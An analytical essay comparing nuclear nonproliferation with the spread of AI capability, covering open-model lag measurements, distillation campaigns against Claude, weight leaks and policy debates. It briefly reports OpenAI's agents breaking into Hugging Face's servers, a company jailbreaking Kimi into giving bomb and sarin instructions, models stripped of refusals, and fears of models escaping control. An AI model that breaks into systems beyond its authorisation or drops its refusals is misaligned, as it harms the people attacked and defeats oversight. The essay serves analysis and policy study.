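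If a government returned a stolen model, it would still have its own copy. Inspectors could make a particular computer overwrite its whole memory with random numbers and read them back, which would prove that the machine no longer held the weights. They could not prove that no copy existed elsewhere. South Africa's nuclear records were useful because enriching uranium consumes ore and electricity and leaves waste in known proportions, so the records would not have added up if it had hidden a bomb. Copying a file consumes no materials, and although the computer may log the copying, the government under suspicion controls the log.

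This problem has already arisen with ordinary personal data. Facebook obtained written assurances that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica and its partners had deleted data taken from millions of users, but in 2018 newspapers reported that copies had survived.

A government that has complied can still be in danger if it cannot prove it. In 1991 Iraq secretly destroyed many of its chemical and biological weapons without keeping proper records. It could not later convince inspectors that they were gone, the sanctions continued, and the United States invaded in 2003 to remove weapons that did not exist. A state accused of holding a stolen model would have similar trouble proving that it had deleted the file, and if deletion brings no relief, the state has little reason to delete it.

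Other governments could still ask the state to take steps they can check, such as closing a public service that runs on the model, handing over some of its chips, or letting inspectors see what its largest data centres are running. Such a deal would limit how many copies of the model the state could run and its ability to sell access to them. It would do little to stop a small team from using the model on one server to plan cyberattacks.

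## Why most states did not want the bomb, and why AI is wanted

Sanctions can deter only a government that wants a bomb, and most governments have never wanted one. *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (Sagan 1996) reported that 57 states were running or building reactors, and that about thirty had the industry and scientists to make a weapon in a crash programme. Kemp's centrifuge histories pointed to motive but did not explain it. Hymans writes in *Theories of Nuclear Proliferation* that American scholars and officials had long assumed any state would value the bomb so highly that only strict supply controls could stop its spread. He thinks history has shown this assumption to be a very poor guide.

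### Sagan's three motives

Most of the scholars Sagan was answering thought that states build the bomb for security. In their view, a state with a nuclear-armed rival must build its own weapon or find an ally that has one, and a state without such a rival has no reason to build one. The Soviet Union fits this explanation well. After Hiroshima, Stalin reportedly told his scientists that the balance had been destroyed and demanded a bomb as soon as possible.

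Sagan accepts that security explains some decisions, but he complains that scholars often start from a decision and work backwards to a threat that "must" have caused it. South Africa shows how this can mislead. President de Klerk attributed his country's arsenal to Soviet expansion and pointed to the Cuban troops in Angola from 1975. But South African scientists had begun the research in 1971 with the minister of mines' authorization, and the prime minister approved a test site in 1974. The first device was too big for an aircraft to carry. Sagan thinks that the nuclear and mining industries wanted explosives for mining and scientific prestige, and that the military purpose came later.

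His second motive is domestic politics, and his main case is India, which first tested a device ten years after China did. India could have had a deterrent by the mid-to-late 1960s if its leaders had agreed that they needed one, but they disagreed. Homi Bhabha, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, claimed that fifty bombs would cost under $21 million, a figure that left out the reactors and separation plants. Prime Minister Shastri thought the price was much too high, but allowed scientists to study a "peaceful" explosion. Bhabha's successor stopped the work, and after he died in 1971, other scientists revived it.

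Indira Gandhi approved the 1974 test with a handful of advisers. The defence minister reportedly heard of the final decision ten days before the explosion and the foreign minister 48 hours before. Gandhi was facing a recession, riots and a railway strike, and in the month after the test her support rose by a third. Sagan admits that this doesn't prove she acted for domestic political reasons, since she never explained her motive. If he is right that she did, even the best-documented link in the Asian chain owed less to China's bomb than the dates suggest. Miller could answer that China's test started the Indian debate that the scientists later won.

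The third motive is the bomb's value as a national symbol. Sagan compares weapons with national airlines, which very poor countries keep because their leaders believe that a modern state has one. After France's first test in 1960, de Gaulle declared in a telegram that the country was stronger and prouder since that morning. By the early 1990s the NPT had changed what a new arsenal symbolized. If Ukraine had kept its Soviet warheads, it would have stood outside the treaty at a time when it wanted recognition and Western aid.

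Security also helps explain Ukraine's decision. The analyst Sherman Garnett, whom Sagan quotes, wrote in 1995 that many Ukrainians found it hard to think of Russia as an enemy to deter with nuclear weapons. Russia has since seized Crimea and invaded the rest of the country, so a Ukrainian government with the same choice today might decide differently. A state that forgoes the bomb because it sees little need for one can change its mind when the threat changes.

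*Examining contending explanatory models of nuclear proliferation*, a comparative study of several countries, defends the security explanation on similar grounds. It concludes that politics and norms matter, but that security considerations shape both. This is plausible for India, where a bomb was popular partly because the country had lost a war to China in 1962.

### Leaders and exporters

In *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation*, Hymans studied leaders of France, Australia, Argentina and India and found that the few with definite nuclear ambitions were what he calls oppositional nationalists. Such leaders see their nation as locked in a struggle with an enemy and as at least that enemy's equal, so they feel both fear and pride. In an article on Australia, he argues that states do not seek their own bomb unless they feel their existence is at stake, and that this feeling is usually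 mistaken.

Hymans's clearest case is Atal Behari Vajpayee, who became India's prime minister in March 1998 and ordered nuclear tests within weeks. In a short piece for Smith College, Hymans quotes Vajpayee telling his men that "there was no need for much thought." But an earlier prime minister, Narasimha Rao, had prepared a test in 1995 and called it off after American satellites spotted the work. So India had wanted to test before Vajpayee took office, though his temperament may explain why he went through with it.

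Solingen explains a government's nuclear choices by who keeps it in power. A ruling coalition that depends on exports, foreign loans and investment has a lot to lose from a bomb, while one that rests on protected industries and the military has much less. Argentina and Brazil both ran programmes in the 1970s that could have led to weapons. In the 1980s civilian governments took over, with support from banks and exporting firms that wanted open markets, and abandoned the military side of the work. A security theorist would have expected Argentina to continue, since it had just lost the Falklands War to a nuclear power. But India opened its economy in 1991 and still tested in 1998, knowing that American sanctions would follow.

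These theories are hard to separate, partly because they explain the same cases. Hymans counts Argentina among the countries whose leaders did not want the bomb, Solingen attributes its restraint to trading interests, and security theorists point out that Argentina and Brazil had not fought each other since 1828. The theories call for different policies, so relying on the wrong one could do harm. An American promise to use nuclear weapons first, if necessary, may calm an ally that fears invasion, but it also helps politicians elsewhere argue that great powers still rely on the bomb.

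### How neighbours reassured one another

A government might like to be the only nuclear power in its region and still prefer a region with no bombs to one where both it and its rival have them. Sagan explains that, from the security point of view, the NPT lets such governments go without the bomb together.

| Who has the bomb | Value to the state, per year |
|---|---|
| only this state | 10 |
| neither state | 8 |
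| both states | 4 |
| only its rival | 0 |

Suppose the state looks twenty years ahead and expects its rival to finish a bomb *L* years after its own. Then

*value of building = 10 × L + 4 × (20 − L) = 80 + 6L*

*value of abstaining, if the rival abstains too = 8 × 20 = 160*

Building a bomb is worthwhile only if the lead, *L*, is more than about 13 years. Inspections make such a long lead unlikely, because the rival will probably hear about the programme well before the bomb is ready. They also make it easier to believe that the rival is not building a bomb. A member that wants to leave the treaty must give three months' notice, which adds a little warning.

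The NPT offered less reassurance in its early years. Robichaud, in Asterisk, compares it to a white picket fence. Membership grew from 46 states to 91 by 1975, but France, China, Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa stayed out. Many early members had no interest in a bomb anyway, so the treaty's high membership partly reflects low demand for the bomb as well as contributing to it.

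In nuclear-weapon-free zones, neighbouring states make the same promise to one another. The Treaty of Tlatelolco, which opened for signature in 1967, bans nuclear weapons from Latin America and the Caribbean. All 33 countries in the region have signed it; Cuba was the last, in 1995. Other treaties cover the South Pacific, South-East Asia, Africa and Central Asia. Argentina and Brazil went further in 1991 and set up a joint agency through which each country's inspectors check the other's nuclear plants.

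The taboo on using nuclear weapons also lowers demand. No state has used one in war since 1945. A government that doesn't expect a nuclear attack has less need to deter one, and it gains less from a weapon it would hardly dare to use. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973, and Argentina seized the Falklands in 1982, although Israel and Britain both had the bomb. Fear of retaliation probably explains part of the restraint, as Sagan says it did with chemical weapons, but it cannot explain why nuclear states have spared enemies that could not strike back.

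### The treaty after its 2026 review

The NPT's members met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026 for their five-yearly review, two months after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the draft agreement shrank from thirteen pages to eight and still failed. Diplomats told them that the American delegation insisted on a sentence saying that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its inspected nuclear sites. The conference president, the Vietnamese ambassador Do Hung Viet, did not put the text forward for adoption and called a third failure in a row "disastrous for this regime".

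The quarrel at the 2026 conference was mostly about who had broken the rules. Iran insists that its programme is civilian, as AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026) reported, even though it has enriched uranium close to weapons grade. It did not claim a right to a bomb. A government that may want a bomb still finds it necessary to deny it, which suggests that the norm against having one still matters. The 2015 conference broke down over a proposed Middle Eastern zone free of weapons of mass destruction, and the 2022 one over a Ukrainian power station that Russia had occupied. So the three failures are poor evidence that more members want nuclear weapons.

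The changes to the disarmament section are more worrying, at least if Sagan's domestic and norms explanations are right. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists what negotiators dropped or weakened, including passages on no first use, on a successor to the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, and on the urgency of disarmament. Flatoff and Kimball write that the five recognised nuclear states worked together to remove specific commitments. If only security motives matter, these changes make little difference, since in that view the promise to disarm was always meant to placate the public. If domestic debate matters, those states have given pro-bomb politicians elsewhere a better argument. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, said that every member's legal obligations remain, but warned the nuclear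 states not to assume that others would keep their side of the bargain regardless.

Iran may test the Non-Proliferation Treaty before its next review in 2031. On 23 November the chairman of the Iranian parliament's national security committee said that parliament could quickly pass a law to leave if the leadership decided to, according to Kommersant's *Парламент Ирана готов «в кратчайшие сроки» выйти из ДНЯО*. Only North Korea has left, and it tested a bomb three years later. Leaving would not prove that Iran had decided to build a bomb, but its neighbours would lose much of the warning that makes it sensible for them not to build their own.

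### The same motives, applied to AI

Most of the motives that kept governments away from the bomb push them towards AI. A nuclear weapon has one use, and its owner can't earn money with it. A general-purpose model can write software, translate documents and answer customers, so businesses pay for it and governments want the resulting tax revenue and economic growth.

Solingen's argument that economic interests restrained nuclear programmes almost reverses for AI. Argentina's banks and exporters opposed a nuclear programme that could cost them foreign markets, but the same firms would now worry about falling behind competitors that use AI. India's nuclear scientists needed a prime minister's support, while AI companies can rely on investors and paying customers. If Hymans is right that only an unusual leader wants a bomb, AI differs in this respect too, because an ordinary finance minister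 would want a model.

No widely shared norm condemns owning an AI model, either. South Korea and Switzerland publicise their national models much as other governments once showed off a new airline. For ordinary commercial uses, a region where both states have good models is better off than one where neither does, so the values of 8 and 4 in the example of the two rivals change places. Abstaining is then worth 80 over the twenty years and building is worth 160 + 2*L, so building is worth more however quickly the rival catches up. Inspections can't make abstaining the better choice in this case, because fear of the rival gives neither state a reason to abstain.

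Some AI safety researchers would dispute the numbers, because they think a sufficiently advanced model could escape its owners' control and harm everyone. If governments came to believe that, both states having such a model would again be worse than neither having it, and inspections would be useful. Robichaud hoped in 2023 for norms of precaution about AI systems that improve themselves. He also noted that the nuclear taboo arose only after people saw what happened at Hiroshima. Sagan adds that norms usually spread when powerful states enforce them. The Royal Navy helped end the slave trade, and the United States and the Soviet Union backed the NPT because it suited them. The United States and China are best placed to enforce a norm against advanced models, but they are also the most eager to build them.

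### The companies' letter

In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, published a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models. According to CBS News, the companies admitted that such models carry "real and distinct risks" but argued that open weights make advanced AI more accessible and let more people find and fix its faults. They also argued that defenders against AI-assisted cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers'.

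There is some evidence for that. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July, Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate, because the safeguards on leading closed models misclassified its work as an attack. But many of the signatories also had a commercial interest. Nvidia sells the chips that people need to run open models, and Google publishes some open models of its own.

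Anthropic, which sells access to closed models and has the opposite interest, did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote a few days later disputing the claim that open weights make it easier to develop safeguards. He thought it at least as likely that "the opposite will be true".

Whichever side is right, the letter shows that restraint is politically much harder for AI than for nuclear weapons. Nuclear companies lobbied to sell reactors and reprocessing plants, which they had to present as civilian goods. The companies that signed the letter were defending the wide distribution of finished AI models.

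### Comparing the bomb with dangerous abilities alone

Defenders of the nuclear comparison can reply that it was only ever about particular dangerous abilities, such as designing a pathogen or breaking into a power grid. On this view, ordinary AI is like electricity, which bomb factories use but nobody tries to stop from spreading.

Demand for such abilities is narrower. Treaties ban biological and chemical weapons, and a government that wants them has to hide it, so the nuclear lessons about shame and reassurance apply fairly well to these weapons. The lessons apply much less well to hacking, because many governments run cyber units openly, no treaty forbids them to own the tools, and they use the same skills to protect their networks.

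Low demand for weapons is also less reassuring when individuals can hold the technology. About 31 governments have explored a nuclear weapons programme, and each needed years of work by a large organisation, which gave others time to object. If a million people download an AI model and one in 100,000 of them wants to use it to make a weapon, that is ten people whom no alliance or trading partner can pressure.

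The larger difficulty is that a model's dangerous abilities come in the same file as its useful ones. A nuclear supplier can sell a country reactor fuel that will not explode without further enrichment, but a developer can't separate a model's abilities like this. A model's refusals also do not last long once its weights are public. CBS News found that Hugging Face listed more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated", the usual name for a model with its refusals removed.

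Mindgard, a company that sells AI security services, took a week to get Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi 2.6 to produce instructions for bombs and the nerve agent sarin. This shows that the model's refusals were weak, but not that the instructions would work or went beyond what a determined reader could find elsewhere.

A developer can try to keep a dangerous ability out of a model's weights, for example by leaving texts about dangerous pathogens out of the training data. This could work for biology, where much of the danger lies in specialised knowledge that most customers don't need. It is much harder for hacking, because a model that can find flaws in a program to fix them can also find them for an attacker. A government that downloads such a model for its tax office therefore gains some ability to attack other countries' computers, even if no minister decided to seek it.

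## How AI capability has spread so far

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the United States, using stolen designs. In 2026, anyone could download an AI model about as good as the best closed models of a few months earlier, although no theft of a frontier model's weights is publicly known. Several groups have measured the lag between open and closed models.

### How far behind the open models are

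Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January. Epoch combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) scored 150 and GPT-5.5 (April 2026) about 158. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the highest-scoring open model available and measured the lag as the time since the last date on which no closed model was clearly better.

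The measured lag depends on what counts as "clearly better". Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results. It counted an open model as having caught up if the model came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. If the open model had to have the higher score outright, the average lag would be six months. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had beaten that score on 18 November, so by the stricter rule K2.6 was at least five months behind on the day of its release. The lag then grew daily until a better open model came out.

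Epoch gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers train harder for the public ones. Closed developers also sometimes withhold their best model, so the comparison leaves it out.

In July the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which tested only hacking ability. It covers two Chinese open models, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on two kinds of exercise. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. Someone with a technical background could typically do 18, while eight called for at least ten years' experience in security. The models had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models of February.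 V4-Pro, released in April, matched a closed model five months older.

The second exercise was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. AISI thinks the attack would take a human expert around 20 hours. On average over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released just under seven months before it, then stalled. AISI can't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the skill for the next step or couldn't keep a long plan going. AISI treats this result as the weaker evidence because the network had no defenders and it has fewer networks than short tasks.

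AISI's overall figure is therefore four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI warns against using this result to draw conclusions about other abilities, or to predict whether open models will match Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models whose hacking ability jumped sharply in April 2026.

On a third measure, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates that this matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. The strongest closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The 3.4-month lag measures only how long ago a closed model reached GLM-5.2's score, so an open model could take much longer than that to reach 60 if the closed models have just made a big jump.

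The figures published since the summer are at the upper end of the range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page puts Zhipu's newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on hacking tests.

| Measurement | What the tests covered | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | many abilities, 2023 to 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | many abilities | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
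| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | many abilities | 3.4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | short hacking tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | attack on a simulated network | just under 7 months for GLM-5.2 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | following furniture assembly in photographs | about 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The table is not evidence of a widening gap, because the tests and the rules for calling a tie differ from row to row. The lag was longer in the early days of chatbots. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis based on the WeirdML benchmark, found that open models took more than a year to match GPT-4. Capability spreads further after publication because strong models keep getting smaller. Epoch found in 2025 that models that can run on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier models of a year or less earlier.

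Most of the leading open models are Chinese, so the lag also roughly measures how far China is behind the United States. Newsday reported in April that a Stanford University study described that gap as "effectively closed". Late in the year, 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* estimated it at six and a half months across dozens of tests, even though the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power.

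That lag is surprisingly short for so large a difference in computing power. If the cost of a given level of performance halves every six and a half months, as older data suggested, a developer with a sixteenth of the leader's budget needs four halvings, or 26 months, to catch up. The comparison is crude, because a country's total computing power is not the budget of its best laboratory, but the rest of the gap must have closed in other ways. 80,000 Hours credits inventive engineers and American help, above all American chips.

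### What an average can hide

If open models are three months behind on nine abilities and eighteen months behind on a tenth, the average lag is four and a half months, which would badly mislead anyone worried only about the tenth. The tenth might well be a dangerous ability, because open developers compete mainly on public tests of skills that customers pay for, such as coding, and few customers pay for help with pathogens.

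The evidence on hacking is mixed. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at hacking when it came out, but "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 then did better than GLM-5.2, but The Decoder reported that it trailed the leading American models by a wide margin in a joint British and American test. The test used 41 flaws in the part of Chrome that runs programs on web pages, and measured how far each model got towards a working attack. The leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent, while K3 failed at the hardest stages.

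A November report by the Republican chairmen of two committees, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) and the select committee on China, describes a much shorter lead. According to the report, an American developer found in September that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release only five months earlier. The foreword does not name the developer, and an American developer has commercial reasons to stress how strong its Chinese rivals are. The finding also covers only one skill, so the two models could still differ in carrying out a whole operation.

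An Epoch experiment published in October makes the claim about exploits more plausible. Browser makers often post a security fix in their public code before users receive the update. An attacker can use the fix to find the flaw and attack users who don't have the update yet. In the experiment, GLM-5.3 turned such fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each.

Criminals may already be using open models. The House Committee on Homeland Security cites public reports that someone broke into several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October, using a Chinese open-source tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. If the reports are right, the attacker chose an open model, but the attack might have succeeded without one.

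None of these measurements covers biology, where a long lead would matter most. The hacking results are a poor guide to biology, because training a model on ordinary programming also improves its hacking.

### Copying by asking questions

Distillation may explain part of the speed. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of sending more than 16 million requests to its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

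| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude, by Anthropic's count | What the laboratory was after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, and grading of answers |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | coding, data analysis, use of software tools, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding and use of software tools |

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the laboratories went through resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers. A single request looked harmless, but the campaigns stood out because hundreds of accounts sent tens of thousands of variations on the same prompt, all aimed at one narrow skill.

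DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might lie behind a completed response, which produces examples of reasoning to train on. It also had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, so the grades could serve as rewards in training another model. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

Anthropic says it identified the laboratories with high confidence from network addresses and data attached to the requests, and that Moonshot's data matched the public profiles of senior staff. It also says that in some cases other companies saw the same actors on their own services. But Anthropic published counts and a description of its methods without the underlying records, so outsiders have to take its attribution on trust. OpenAI had sent its own memo on distillation to the House China committee on 12 February,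 according to The Next Web. The Chinese government has rejected American accusations of this kind, and in September it threatened countermeasures if Washington tried to constrain Chinese models, Tom's Hardware reported.

Anthropic also claims that these laboratories' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. The number of answers it reports gives some reason for doubt. If answers averaged 2,000 tokens, the 16 million collected in the three campaigns would total 32 billion tokens, of which DeepSeek's 150,000 answers would account for 300 million. DeepSeek said it trained V3, its main model of December 2024, on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the three campaigns would have collected the equivalent of about 0.2 per cent of that model's training text. A small amount of well-chosen material can matter a lot late in training, when a developer is teaching a model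 to reason or use tools, and Anthropic may have missed other campaigns. Still, the laboratories had to build a capable model themselves before Claude's answers could improve it.

The White House has reason to play up the damage from distillation, yet its April memorandum, as quoted by Defense One (2026), says that models made this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Moonshot's Kimi K3 fits that description. Besides accusing Moonshot of distillation in July, the White House said that the company may have trained models on advanced hardware it had no authorisation to obtain, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026). If both claims are true, K3 was still well behind at building attacks even though Moonshot had the data and the chips.

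Distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers, should pass on coding or data analysis more fully than the most dangerous skills. One plausible reason is that closed developers block many requests for help with attacks, so the rival gets few examples of what the original model refuses to do. A stolen copy of the original model's weights, however, contains everything that model can do.

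### Stolen and leaked weights

Few thefts of model weights are publicly known, according to a Reuters story of 30 September 2026 about letters that US congressman Ro Khanna had sent to the AI laboratories. The known cases involve models well short of the frontier.

In October 2022 intruders broke into NovelAI, a small company that sells AI writing and drawing tools, and the weights of its image generator were soon circulating online. In January 2024 a model appeared online that turned out to be an old Mistral model, and the company's chief executive blamed an employee of an early customer.

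The best-known leak is of LLaMA, a family of language models that Meta announced in February 2023. Meta gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them, but about a week later someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Meta's efforts to have copies removed did little to stop them spreading. Researchers at Stanford soon showed that someone with the weights could make a passable chatbot for less than $600. They had an OpenAI model write 52,000 examples of instructions and answers, then trained the smallest LLaMA on them.

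The leak mattered less than people feared at the time, partly because Meta released the next version, Llama 2, that July for almost anyone to download. The leak had given outsiders a head start of about four and a half months. LLaMA was also not the best model available. OpenAI released GPT-4 less than two weeks after the leak, and its weights have never become public.

Two incidents in the autumn of 2026 suggest that the leading laboratories are not hard to get into. *AI #190*, by the blogger thezvi, reported that OpenAI had caught an employee planting a physical bug. Two weeks later, *AI #192*, also by thezvi, described how friendly hackers had got into Anthropic's internal Slack messages through flaws in other companies' software. Such messages could help an intruder learn who has access to the separate server that holds the model weights.

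Few thefts are known, but this is weak evidence that thefts are rare, because copying is so hard to detect. The lag of Chinese models behind American ones is some indirect evidence that Chinese companies have not stolen the best American model's weights. A company that had them could have offered an equally good service within weeks, and none appears to have done so. The lag is not evidence about whether a government has stolen a model and kept it for its own spies.

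### How much a theft would add

If the recent pattern holds, someone who fails to steal a frontier model can download something comparable four to seven months later, so for most uses a theft gains only a few months. Pakistan had no public substitute for a centrifuge plant to fall back on in 1976 if Khan had come home without his blueprints.

A lag of a few months can still be valuable. AISI describes it as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can fix their systems before attackers have similar tools. According to the House committee, keeping Mythos Preview from the public gave defenders about five months to prepare. A thief who had copied the model in April would have had it while defenders were only starting to look for the flaws it could find. A thief who stayed inside the developer's network could take each new model as it appeared, with no lag.

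Stealing a model's weights would do most to spread AI capability where no comparable open model is on the way. If a developer built a model with a rare ability in biology and kept it private, and no open developer was working on anything similar, open models might take years to match that ability, even if their average lag stayed at four months. The model's weights would therefore be more worth stealing than those of an ordinary coding assistant.

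The lag also depends on a few companies continuing to publish their models. The House Committee on Homeland Security says that leading Chinese developers are losing large sums, that some of their new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and that the Chinese government has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. If the Chinese laboratories kept their best models to themselves, they would still be about six months behind the Americans, but everyone who relies on downloaded models would fall further behind. A stolen frontier model, or a stolen Chinese one, would then be worth more to those outsiders.

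## Preventing spread or preparing for it: the policy dispute

As long as downloadable models trail the best closed ones by a few months, governments can try to lengthen that gap or use it to prepare hospitals, power companies and laboratories for better-equipped attackers. Writers on AI policy call the first approach nonproliferation, a term borrowed from the nuclear field, and the second resilience. Few want only one, but they disagree over which deserves most of the money and political effort, and over how relevant the nuclear record is to that choice.

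### What AI writers have taken from the nuclear record

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, searched academic databases and the web for articles, preprints and reports in English, then checked their reference lists for more. She considered only works that were mainly about the risks or governance of AI and explicitly used the nuclear case. She left out works that mentioned the comparison without studying any nuclear event or theory, and works that made no recommendations. She sorted the rest by the problem they address.

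| Problem | Nuclear history that writers use | A lesson that some of them draw |
|---|---|---|
| Early control of a new technology | wartime secrecy, the Baruch Plan | rivals will reject a scheme that locks in one country's lead |
| International security | deterrence, controls on fissile material | control the supply of advanced chips |
| Treaties and international bodies | the IAEA, arms control | check hardware, because software is too hard to verify |
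| Safety rules within a country | reactor regulators, liability law | make developers show beforehand that a risk is below a set limit |

The Baruch Plan was a 1946 American proposal to hand all dangerous nuclear activity to an international body. It failed partly because the Soviet Union saw it as a way to preserve the American lead.

Hatz argues that we can learn from the differences between AI and nuclear technology, which critics often cite to dismiss nuclear-style proposals for AI. Several writers she discusses started with the IAEA as a model, saw that inspectors can't count software as they count plutonium, and proposed monitoring chips instead. She adds that the nuclear case provided precise terms for strategic rivalry and made bold ideas respectable, since the physicist Niels Bohr had once proposed international control of atomic energy to Churchill and Roosevelt.

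Her reply is fair, but the way she selected works favours it, because someone who thought the nuclear case irrelevant would rarely have studied it closely enough to be included. Her reply also sets a low bar for a useful analogy, since a mismatch with aviation or biosecurity would teach something too. Klyman and Piliero mention Cambridge researchers who suggested 55 analogies for AI.

### The case for keeping dangerous models out of reach

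The best-known nonproliferation plan is part of *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in 2025 by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, sets out the reasoning behind such plans. The argument is that AI will get much better at programming and science, which could help terrorists break into a power grid or make a new pathogen. There are enough terrorists that some will try, no country can reliably stop such attacks today, and one might kill thousands or millions of people. Governments must therefore keep models with these abilities from spreading. Toner accepts all of this except the conclusion.

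The plan has three parts:

- Compute security. Governments track where advanced chips are, so that they can limit who gets them.
- Information security. Developers lock down the weights of any model that could do great harm.
- Safeguards in the models. Developers build in measures that make a model less likely to help with an attack.

A model's safeguards resemble the permissive action link, a coded lock that stops anyone without the code from setting off a nuclear warhead. Klyman and Piliero write that the United States shared this technology with the Soviet Union because each side was safer if the other's weapons were locked. A model's refusals give much weaker protection than these locks once someone else has the weights.

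Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang direct this part of their strategy at terrorists and other rogue groups. For rival great powers they rely on deterrence, in which a state would sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance. The nuclear record is therefore less useful to them, because alliances and sanctions have little effect on terrorist groups. Lopez Conte (2026) warns in *Open-source AI and its implications for international security*, written for the UN's disarmament research institute, that the risk of open models spreading among malicious groups is growing faster than the policy response.

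Security Council Resolution 1540 orders every state to outlaw attempts by non-state groups to get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Pan and Cheng (2025), in *Unleashing AI for Peace*, want governments to affirm that this obligation covers the risks from AI. But terrorists have probably failed to build a bomb because they can't get the fissile material, not because of laws. Using a downloaded AI model requires no material that is similarly hard to get.

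Robichaud argues in Asterisk that "the possible is not inevitable", with the bomb as his example, and his argument doesn't depend on any one plan. He is answering Sam Altman of OpenAI, who in 2019 paraphrased the physicist Robert Oppenheimer as saying that technology happens because it is possible. Robichaud advises people who want to control AI to look for choke points, and he thinks computing power is the most likely one. He also advises them not to despair if the first rules are weak, since the nuclear rules took three decades and several shocks to become strict.

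There was time to strengthen the early NPT because the states it was meant to stop were slow to develop weapons. There might be only months to strengthen a weak rule about AI before the capability it covers is free to download.

### The case for preparing

Toner objects that controls on chips may limit who can build the most advanced model, which gets more expensive every year, but any particular ability, such as engineering smallpox in a garage, gets cheaper every year and so becomes harder to keep from terrorists. She compares this to the amount of uranium needed for a small bomb shrinking year after year. Inspectors would begin by watching enrichment plants and end up investigating anyone with a large plot of land, since soil naturally contains a little uranium.

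She would treat the gap between the best models and the freely available ones as an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. Governments could use it to train the companies that run water and power systems, get the newest models into security software, stockpile protective equipment and pay for vaccines that work against many viruses. She also favours lengthening the buffer, for instance by having developers keep new models private for a while.

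Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, oppose nonproliferation more strongly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they tell policymakers to reject it because it depends on a single barrier. If weights leak, or someone finds a cheaper way to train, a country with no other defences is exposed. They want many smaller defences, such as early warning systems, compulsory accident reports and more technical staff in government. They also think that restricting AI to a few companies creates a new danger, because when many services run on one model, a flaw in it exposes them all, much as flaws in Microsoft Windows once let worms spread.

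In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan consider the harm that enforcement could do. In the 1990s the American government restricted exports of encryption software because it thought the software would help criminals, and it even investigated a programmer for releasing some. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking. Kapoor and Narayanan expect similar controls on AI to grow. People would get around each one, and the government would move from voluntary testing to licences and then to a ban on open weights.

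Others object to the nuclear model without proposing resilience instead. In the AI Frontiers essay, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn favor relying on existing standards bodies, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. They compare AI with education, noting that more physics graduates would also make it easier for a country to build a bomb, yet nobody regulates degrees like weapons. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, also thinks nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

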